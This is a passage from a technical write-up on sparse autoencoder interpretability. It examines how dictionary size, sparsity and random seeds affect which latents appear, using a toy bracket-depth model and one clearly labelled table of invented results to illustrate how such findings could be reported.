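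In the same post, a latent for "talk" in a dictionary of 24,576 had one meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the dictionary of 49,152, it split into seven latents. The ones the post lists include latents for "talk" as a noun, "talk" at the start of a sentence, and phrases like "let's talk about". All of them kept the original meta-latent, and most added others for their particular context. This matches the fused depth latents, which all share $u$. But Bart and colleagues trained this meta-SAE on the directions of all eight dictionaries together. Broad latents recur across several of these dictionaries, so training favored giving them their own meta-latents whether or not they are more basic.

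Meta-latents may not be atoms either. A meta-SAE also has a dictionary size, and its latents closely resemble those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Bart and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. They do not claim to have found the true atoms, and would not be surprised if meta-latents were about as atomic as the latents of any SAE of that size.

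Small dictionaries leave out some features, while large ones contain combinations of features. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. This is well supported for the SAEs they trained, but it concerns only one way of training them, so a model could still have a canonical list that the usual loss fails to find.

### Training the same dictionary again

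In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order for both and varied only the starting weights.

They paired the latents one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it with the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of latents were shared, and only 30 percent in an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

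Three settings changed the overlap between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M:

- A larger dictionary lowered it.
- A larger $k$ also lowered it.
- Longer training raised it.

On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 SAEs used a sparsity penalty, found matches for 94 percent of latents at equal size. They also required only decoder directions to match. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning (2024)* also describes its GPT-2 training runs as robust across two seeds.

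After seven more runs on Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42 percent chance of recurring in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3 percent, would be missing from all eight. So some latents must recur in nearly every run, while others almost never recur.

A convincing label does not show which kind a latent is. One SAE had a latent for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations, and its label predicted its firing well, scoring 0.85 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.44, fired on punctuation marks. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have seen the first latent.

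These results are strong evidence that TopK training does not return a unique set of features, but weaker evidence that the model itself has no unique set. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss having many local minima, so a better training method might reach the same solution every time. They view SAE features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

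The recovery rates for the molecule model have no same-size baseline of this kind, and a figure as low as 42 percent shows that this could matter a lot.

### Choosing a size for the task

In response, Leask and colleagues recommend that researchers try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. They tested how well the single best latent classified text in eight datasets, and the best dictionary size varied by dataset. In a second test, they tried to remove one concept from the activations without damaging others. Performance generally fell as dictionaries grew, though not with every increase in size.

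Choosing a dictionary by how well it performs on a task works when the goal is to classify or edit text. A "depth three or more" latent may be ideal for finding deeply nested brackets, and a depth-3 latent may be ideal for changing which bracket the model closes. But task performance can't show whether the model itself distinguishes depth 3 from depth 4. A small dictionary might perform best just because the task uses coarse labels.

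### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues argue that the loss function, not the idea of a dictionary, causes much of the trouble. In their Matryoshka SAE, with nested dictionaries of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots$, the first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation without help from the others, as do the first $m_2$, and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\Big\|x-b-\sum_{i\le m} z_i\,d_i\Big\|^2 + \text{auxiliary loss}.$$

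The bracket example shows why this protects general latents. Suppose the nested sizes are 1 and 5, at most two latents can be active, and $a=b=1$. If the first latent were the fused one for depth 1, the one-latent dictionary would miss every other depth entirely, with an average error of 1. A general latent that fires on every opening bracket has an error of 0.655, and the other four latents can then supply the difference for each depth exactly. The nested loss is therefore lower with a general latent, whereas the ordinary TopK loss with $k=2$ was the same with or without one on these tokens.

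The small-model evidence comes from a four-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Bussmann and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on it with 30 to 10,000 latents. In the dictionary of 300, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the dictionary of 1,000, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same L0 had specific latents for Lily and Sue, and a general female-word latent that still fired on both names. This is one of the few cases where researchers have traced a single property across dictionary sizes in a small model, although Bussmann and colleagues chose the example by hand.

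The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The table uses Chanin and colleagues' first-letter tests to compare the result with a BatchTopK SAE at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Average latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Matryoshka SAEs bring large gains with a small loss of accuracy. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the model's activations with Matryoshka reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK reconstructions, at least at higher L0. Training took about 50 percent longer. On most measures, Matryoshka SAEs also held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

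This is good evidence that having many latents does not inevitably cause absorption, but it does not make the dictionary canonical. In the bracket example, the general latent points along $u$ plus a weighted average of the depth directions, so its similarity with $u$ is 0.86 and it leans towards the common depths. The latents also depend on the nested sizes, and the researcher has to choose a list of these instead of a single size. If the smallest dictionary had two latents, one could cover depth 1 and the other the remaining depths, leaving no general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* also takes the view that nested training does not fully solve the problems of SAEs.

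### Making training runs agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that SAEs often disagree between runs but reject the conclusion that they must. They want researchers to report consistency routinely and to treat it as a goal when designing SAEs. Their measure pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one and averages the similarities,

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

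where $\pi$ runs over all possible pairings. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, it reached 0.80.

This average of 0.80 can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's 42 percent, because it measures similarity and theirs is a share of latents. If 60 percent of latents matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.55, the average would still be 0.80, but 40 percent would have no good match. Song and colleagues also chose each SAE's settings to maximise this score, so 0.80 is close to the best they could achieve.

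Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent fired. Average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most frequent. Latents for rare values of a structural property, such as great depth or an unusual fragment, are therefore the least likely to reappear in another run.

Their experiments on artificial data show how dictionary size affects agreement when the true number of features is known.

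| True features | Latents | Match with true features | Match between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

SAEs with too many latents each recovered nearly all the true features, but their extra latents differed between training runs. When there were too few latents, the SAEs matched both the true features and each other less closely. Poor agreement between SAEs therefore cannot show on its own whether a dictionary is too large or too small.

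Song and colleagues support their optimism with a theorem from dictionary learning. Suppose two dictionaries of equal size both reconstruct the data exactly with $k$ latents per token, and neither allows two different $k$-latent reconstructions of the same vector. If the data contain a sufficiently varied set of combinations, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem uses a set of $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ examples, where $n$ is the number of latents in each dictionary. Even for $n=64$ and $k=4$, that is about 1.6 trillion examples.

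Real SAEs never reconstruct exactly, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Structural properties also make the variety condition hard to meet, because an opening bracket always has one depth and a depth never occurs without a bracket. This is why the bracket example has two exact dictionaries, one shared and one fused, with different numbers of latents.

Song and colleagues also disagree with Paulo and Belrose about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues compared seven types, including a Matryoshka SAE, and ranked TopK and BatchTopK highest. The standard L1 SAE did worse, partly because many of its latents rarely fired, and these matched poorly. Tuning may matter as much as the type of SAE.

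A more basic limit is that runs can agree perfectly and still all omit the same latent. In the bracket example, this could happen to the general latent, because an L1 penalty favours the fused latents whatever the seed. A different dictionary size could also give equally consistent but different latents. Song and colleagues partly recognise this, since they treat consistency as a requirement to meet before asking whether latents are complete or atomic.

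### Stable groups of latents

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that individual latents may be the wrong thing to compare. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k=64$. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match with a similarity of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent.

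The paper reports that 45 to 52 percent of latents were stable and 8 to 10 percent were unstable, with the figures varying for what seems to be the same setup. Longer training did not remove the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. An L1 SAE at a similar L0 had only 0.3 percent unstable latents, but it explained 83 percent of the variance instead of 89. Its greater stability agrees with Paulo and Belrose's results for L1 SAEs.

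Gerasimov and colleagues also varied dictionary size on three models. The table shows five of their nine combinations of model and layer.

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 | Unstable, 16,384 | Unstable, 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
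| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases and rose in two, while the unstable share rose in five and fell in four. So larger dictionaries are usually somewhat less reproducible, as Paulo and Belrose found, but the effect varies widely by layer. The jump to 46.8 percent in Pythia could come from latents that rarely fire and so stay close to their random starting directions.

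Unstable latents had less effect on the model than stable ones. Because unstable latents fire less often, the researchers removed four of them for every stable latent. Removing the stable latents still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of automatic descriptions of unstable latents, compared with 11 percent for stable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned letters and the starts of words more often, while those of stable latents more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions. This difference matters because structural properties include both spelling and syntax. A latent for words beginning with "Tro" was unstable, while one for words beginning with L was stable. If splitting typically produces narrow latents like the first, the pieces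 of a split property may be much less reproducible than the general latent they replace. Gerasimov and colleagues did not test this directly.

Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but their directions occupied similar regions of the activation space in every run. The main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs learn the same subspace but with different axes.

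They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had their own directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the subspace they spanned was much more similar between runs than expected by chance. A property stored along a curve could behave the same way, with each run placing its latents at different points along it.

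The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The region the unstable latents occupy still fills more than half of the space, so the finding is not very specific. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that some latents may be unstable for other reasons.

A control experiment supports using stability to test whether latents reflect what the model has learned. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but automatic labels could still score well. The researchers also built new dictionaries from latents that recurred across runs. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

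Comparing subspaces removes some of the arbitrariness but gives less specific information. If SAEs trained on a bracket model all placed their depth latents in the same plane, that would be good evidence that the plane contains information about depth. But because a plane has no preferred axes, this result would not show whether the model represents depths 3 and 4 as separate categories or as neighbouring points on a curve.

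## How to report a result that depends on dictionary size

Splitting can lower an SAE's score for a property even when the model has not changed. In the bracket example, the only latent in the smallest dictionary fires on every opening bracket and nothing else, so its F1 for "opening bracket" is 1. After a full split, the best single latent is the one for depth 1. Its precision is still 1, because it never fires on a closing bracket, but its recall is 0.5, because half of the opening brackets are deeper, so its F1 falls to 0.67. The four depth latents together still fire on every opening bracket, so the group has an F1 of 1.

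### Score one latent, several latents and the whole group

The table gives F1 scores at each dictionary size, using the best groupings of depths from the bracket example. A set of latents counts as firing when any latent in it fires.

| Latents | "Opening bracket": best latent | Best two | Best three | All four | "Depth 3": best latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | | | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | | | 0.46 |
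| 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1.00 | | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best-latent score for "opening bracket" drops to 0.67 at the first split and stays there as splitting continues. In the same sweep, the score for "depth 3" rises. A researcher who tests only one property could therefore report that larger dictionaries are worse or better, depending on how broad the property is.

For a property as common as "opening bracket", correlation is worth reporting alongside F1. A latent that fires on every token has the same F1 as the depth-1 latent, but only the depth-1 latent clearly correlates with the property (0.58).

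A k-sparse probe, which uses only k latents, gives the scores for sizes between one latent and the whole group. The researcher should choose the latents using one set of strings and score them on another, because a large enough group will fit almost any property by chance.

Splitting might also dilute scores that come from a model's weights instead of its activations. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. They called a latent a query specialist if, in at least one attention head, more than 95 percent of its simulated attention went to ten latents. In Gemma 2 9B, 53.82 percent of latents qualified, and in Llama 3.1 8B, 9.75 percent did.

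Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one reason for the gap, since the Llama dictionary has 32,768 latents and the Gemma dictionary has 16,384. If a direction $x$ splits into $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, each piece has only a fraction of the original attention score. This remains a hypothesis because the two models and their SAEs differ in many other ways. The algebra also omits their method's normalisation of each direction, which would cancel $\alpha$.

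Dilution can still occur when the pieces point in different directions. With $a=b=1$, a fused depth latent has a similarity of 0.71 with the common direction $u$, compared with 0.86 for the single latent in the smallest dictionary. An attention head that reads only $u$ would respond less to the fused latent. Training dictionaries of several sizes on one model would show how much this matters.

### Train several sizes and count the live latents

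Two dictionary sizes are too few to show whether a missing latent has disappeared permanently. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on two large text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. In tests on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, a latent for the broad category sometimes disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned at a larger size.

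Peng and colleagues suggest that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features, and that a larger SAE finds more of them, starting with the most common. Their result is the strongest evidence so far against the view that larger dictionaries only become more specific. It doesn't contradict the bracket example, where an L1 penalty removes the general latent at any size that has room for the fused ones. Their theory requires a suitable sparsity level, and TopK with $k=2$ doesn't favor fused latents in the bracket example. Their models are also far larger than any bracket model, so we don't know whether lost latents return in small models.

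Peng and colleagues say a latent recovers a feature's direction if the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold, and recovers its activation if the F1 score between their firings exceeds a threshold. Reports should give both measures, because two latents can point in similar directions and still fire on different tokens, as in the bracket example. They should also include several seeds at each size, since many latents can differ between two runs at the same size.

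A report should give the number of live latents next to the nominal dictionary size. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* cites a dictionary of 34 million latents, trained by Templeton and colleagues in 2024, in which 64.7 percent were dead. That leaves about 12 million live latents. The report should also give the number of dense latents, measured before any density filter.

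Reporting only the share of the dictionary or only the number of latents can mislead in a similar way. In GPT-2 Small, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that the share of latents tied to a single token rose from 0.8 percent at an expansion factor of 4 to 1.48 percent at 32, while the number of such latents rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 25 to 364.

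### Decide what "the same sparsity" means

A change in L0 can be mistaken for an effect of dictionary size. In the bracket example, the shared latents can reconstruct a token only if two of them are active at once. If L0 falls as the dictionary grows, the general latent could disappear because of the increased sparsity alone.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows how a badly chosen L0 distorts latents. The toy data had five features, each active on 40 percent of inputs, and the first was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE learned all five features when its L0 was 2, the true average number active per input. When an SAE started from this correct solution and was trained with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the first feature.

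An SAE with incorrect latents can have a lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary. In a larger toy dataset with 50 features and an average of 11 active, an SAE restricted to an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary at the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Training therefore moves the SAE away from the correct latents when L0 is too low. An L0 that is too high also mixes features, although many latents stay correct.

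Holding L0 equal across dictionary sizes doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the best L0 may depend on size. An average of 11 of the 50 toy features are active at once. A dictionary of 25 latents can cover only half of the features, and an average of 7.6 of the 25 most common are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the cleanest latents at an L0 near 7.6, and they expect narrower SAEs to have a lower best L0 in general. Some researchers hold the share of active latents constant instead. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* uses 0.8 percent for expansion factors from 4 to 32 on GPT-2 Small, which implies that L0 rises from about 25 to 197.

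Researchers can avoid choosing a single rule for setting L0 by training each dictionary size at several values. They can then compare the sizes twice, once at a common L0 and once with each size at its own best L0. If the general latent disappears in both comparisons, dictionary size is a more likely cause than L0.

To find the best L0, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap:

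$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|.$$

This average rises if many latents contain parts of the same features. In the toy data, it was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probes also performed best at about 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure especially for biology and chemistry models, which often lack labelled tests. They warn that the minimum can be broad, so the measure is better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding the best one.

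Average overlap between latents needs extra care in small models. Random directions in 64 dimensions already have an average overlap of about 0.10, which could hide a modest increase. The measure also gives better scores to perpendicular latents, so it would rank the shared bracket latents above the fused ones whether or not the model has a separate direction for "opening bracket". For brackets and molecules, a program can supply the labels, so scores computed directly against those labels should carry more weight.

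### Compare with random dictionaries and an untrained model

In a larger dictionary, some latent is more likely to match a property by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much chance can explain by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, every decoder direction stays random and only the encoder and biases are trained. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

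The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. The probing rows give accuracy on tasks such as identifying a text's language or topic, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing row measures whether modifying some latents changes one fact about a subject without affecting others.

| | Fully trained | Frozen decoder | Soft-frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
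| Variance explained | 85% | 57% | 79% |
| Probe on best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Probe on best five | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. This is convincing for single-latent probes, where random directions score only 0.03 lower. But their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong for the frozen decoder, which is much worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen decoder comes closer, but the frozen decoder is the cleaner control because the soft-frozen one isn't really random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, which is plenty for detecting the feature.

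This control matters even more for small models. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of only about 0.09 with any given direction. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 1,024 reaches about 0.4. Because the chance level rises with the number of latents, the researcher has to train a random dictionary at every size and give it the same choice of group size as the real one.

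A baseline using an untrained model tests whether the property was already present before the model learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs found features even in transformers with random weights. A bracket model would probably show this clearly. Its random token vectors already distinguish opening brackets from closing ones, so an SAE could find a near-perfect "opening bracket" latent before the model is trained. Even depth could be partly readable, because attention with random weights may spread almost evenly over the earlier tokens, and their average reflects how many of them are opening brackets. The untrained baseline should therefore use the score for depth itself.

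A linear probe on the raw activations completes the comparison by showing how much information was available to the SAE. Its accuracy is the same at every dictionary size. If the probe predicts depth almost perfectly and the latents do not, the SAE has lost the information. If the probe fails too, a larger dictionary is unlikely to help.

### Edit the whole group

None of these scores shows that the model uses a property. One way to test use is to edit the activations without an SAE, so that the result doesn't depend on dictionary size. Varadi and colleagues added their probe's direction for remaining bonds to the activations of their molecule model. This raised the probability of double and triple bonds and lowered that of single bonds, but it rarely changed the model's choice.

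To test an SAE's latents, the researcher should edit every latent in the group together. A latent for depth 4 fires on only 10 percent of opening brackets, so editing it alone can have only a small effect on average. But setting the whole group to zero removes too much. Fused latents contain the common direction $u$, so the model would lose the information that the token is an opening bracket, not just its depth. Replacing the group's contribution with its average avoids this. Let $G$ be the group and let

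$$c(x) = \sum_{i\in G} z_i\,d_i$$

be what it adds to the reconstruction. At each opening bracket, the edited activation is

$$x' = x - c(x) + \bar{c},$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average of $c(x)$ over all opening brackets. The edit removes the differences between depths that the group carries and leaves everything else in place, including the SAE's reconstruction error. If a small dictionary has one latent that fires equally at every depth, the edit does nothing, as it should, because that latent contains no information about depth.

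A control edit should move the activation equally far in an unrelated direction. Liu and Deng used a similar control for single latents. They compared each latent that promoted a coherent set of tokens with a control latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of almost the same length. Removing the token-promoting latent changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, while removing the control changed it by at most 0.13. However, they chose prompts that activated the tested latent most strongly, but the control latent only had to fire. The size of the removed vector depends on activation as well as decoder length, so the control edits may have been much smaller. Matching the distance $\|c(x)-\bar{c}\|$ at each token solves this problem for the bracket group.

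### A reporting table

The blank table below collects these measurements for a property with several values, such as depth.

| Quantity | Reason to report it | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | Sparsity can imitate a size effect | | | |
| Live latents | Dead latents inflate the nominal size | | | |
| Dense latents | Filters remove general latents first | | | |
| Latents in the group | Describes the split | | | |
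| General property: best latent, best two, group | Splitting lowers only the first scores | | | |
| Specific values: group | Shows what the dictionary distinguishes | | | |
| Same, random dictionary | Chance matches | | | |
| Same, untrained model | Structure present before training | | | |
| Same, probe on raw activations | Information available to the SAE | | | |
| Similarity to next size, to another seed and at random | Separates size from chance and from variation between runs | | | |
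| Effect of editing the group, and control | Whether the model uses the property | | | |

The next table fills it in with **invented numbers**. They describe TopK SAEs trained on the 64-dimensional activations of a two-layer bracket model, with five seeds per size. The strings have the same four depths and frequencies as before. Depth accuracy is the share of opening brackets whose depth a probe on the group identifies correctly. Always guessing depth 1 would score 0.50. Similarity is the average best cosine similarity of decoder directions. The last two rows give the drop in accuracy on closing brackets, in percentage points.

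| Invented results | 32 latents | 128 latents | 512 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average L0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Live latents | 32 | 119 | 290 |
| Dense latents | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Latents in the group | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Opening bracket" F1, best latent | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| "Opening bracket" F1, best two | | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| "Opening bracket" F1, group | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Depth accuracy, group | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
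| Depth accuracy, random dictionary | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Depth accuracy, untrained model | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Depth accuracy, raw activations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Similarity to next size | 0.86 | 0.83 | |
| Similarity to another seed, same size | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of random directions to next size | 0.32 | 0.37 | |
| Accuracy lost, group edit | 1 | 22 | 57 |
| Accuracy lost, control edit | 1 | 2 | 3 |

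### Claims the table supports

These results would support the claim that "depth is linearly decodable from this model's activations, the model uses it to choose closing brackets, and our 512-latent SAE divides it four ways." The raw probe supports the first part. The group edit supports the second, since it lowers performance by 57 points, while an equally large control edit lowers it by 3. The third part describes a particular SAE, so the report should also give its type, L0 and number of seeds.

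The results would not support the claim that "the model has four depth features". The group contains one, two or four latents depending on the dictionary size, which the researcher chose. The data also contains only four depths, so a dictionary with one latent per depth had to produce four. A TopK SAE can return four clean depth latents even when the model stores depth along a line. To say more about the model, the researcher would need to examine the average activation at each depth, as described earlier, and repeat the sweep on deeper strings.

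The column for 32 latents shows how a small dictionary can lead to a false negative claim. Someone who trained only that dictionary would find that the group contains no information about depth and that editing it has almost no effect. They might conclude that the model ignores depth, although the raw probe predicts it with 99 percent accuracy.

In the similarity rows, latents in the dictionary of 128 have an average similarity of 0.83 with their best matches in the dictionary of 512. The average is only 0.91 even when the matches come from another run with 128 latents, so much of the shortfall from 1 comes from variation between runs rather than from the change in size.

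### Choosing one size

Sometimes a researcher needs a single dictionary, for example to label its latents by hand. One way to choose is by description length, the number of bits needed to write down the activations using the dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed this approach for SAEs in 2024. In a simple version, each active latent costs $\log_2 n$ bits to name, where $n$ is the dictionary size, plus $b$ bits to record its strength. The average cost per token is then

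$$L_0\,(\log_2 n + b).$$

Storing the dictionary takes extra bits, but spread over millions of tokens they are negligible for a small model. With $b=8$ and an L0 of 4, a dictionary of 128 latents needs 60 bits per token and one of 512 needs 68. The larger dictionary is worthwhile only if it lowers L0 to about 3.5 without increasing the error. Choosing by bit count therefore penalizes splitting that doesn't make the code sparser, which is an advantage over choosing by reconstruction error.

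But the fused bracket latents still give a shorter description length. Naming one of four latents and recording its strength takes 10 bits, while the shared dictionary needs two of five latents, which takes about 20.6 bits. Minimizing description length finds a compact code for the activations, which may not be the code that the model's later layers use.

Description lengths can also be compared fairly only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that description length therefore can't be used to choose L0 at a fixed dictionary size, because changing L0 changes the error. Matching error also conflicts with matching L0 across sizes, so the two comparisons need separate sets of SAEs. Peng and colleagues use "description length" to mean the maximum number of features needed to describe one input, so their results don't measure how many bits a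 dictionary saves.

When researchers choose a dictionary size by task performance, as Leask and colleagues recommend, their choice depends on the task. In the first table of this section, they would choose the dictionary with one latent for a task that needs one latent for "opening bracket", but the dictionary with four for a task that needs one for "depth 3". They should choose the size on different strings from those used for the final score, because otherwise the best of many sizes will look better than it is.

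For small models, the computation required is rarely a reason to skip the sweep. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor to train each SAE on 500 million tokens. Most of the computation in training an SAE scales with the number of latents times the dimension of the activations. This product is about 5,000 times smaller for an SAE with 512 latents on 64-dimensional activations than for Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs on Gemma. By this measure, training 120 of the smaller SAEs, enough for eight sizes, five seeds and three values of L0, would take less than 3 percent of the computation for one Gemma SAE, if each SAE saw the same number of tokens. Small jobs use graphics processors inefficiently, so the actual saving in time would be smaller. An SAE with 8,192 latents on a molecule model's 512-dimensional activations needs about one fortieth as much computation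 per token as the Gemma SAE, so a full grid there would take more planning.
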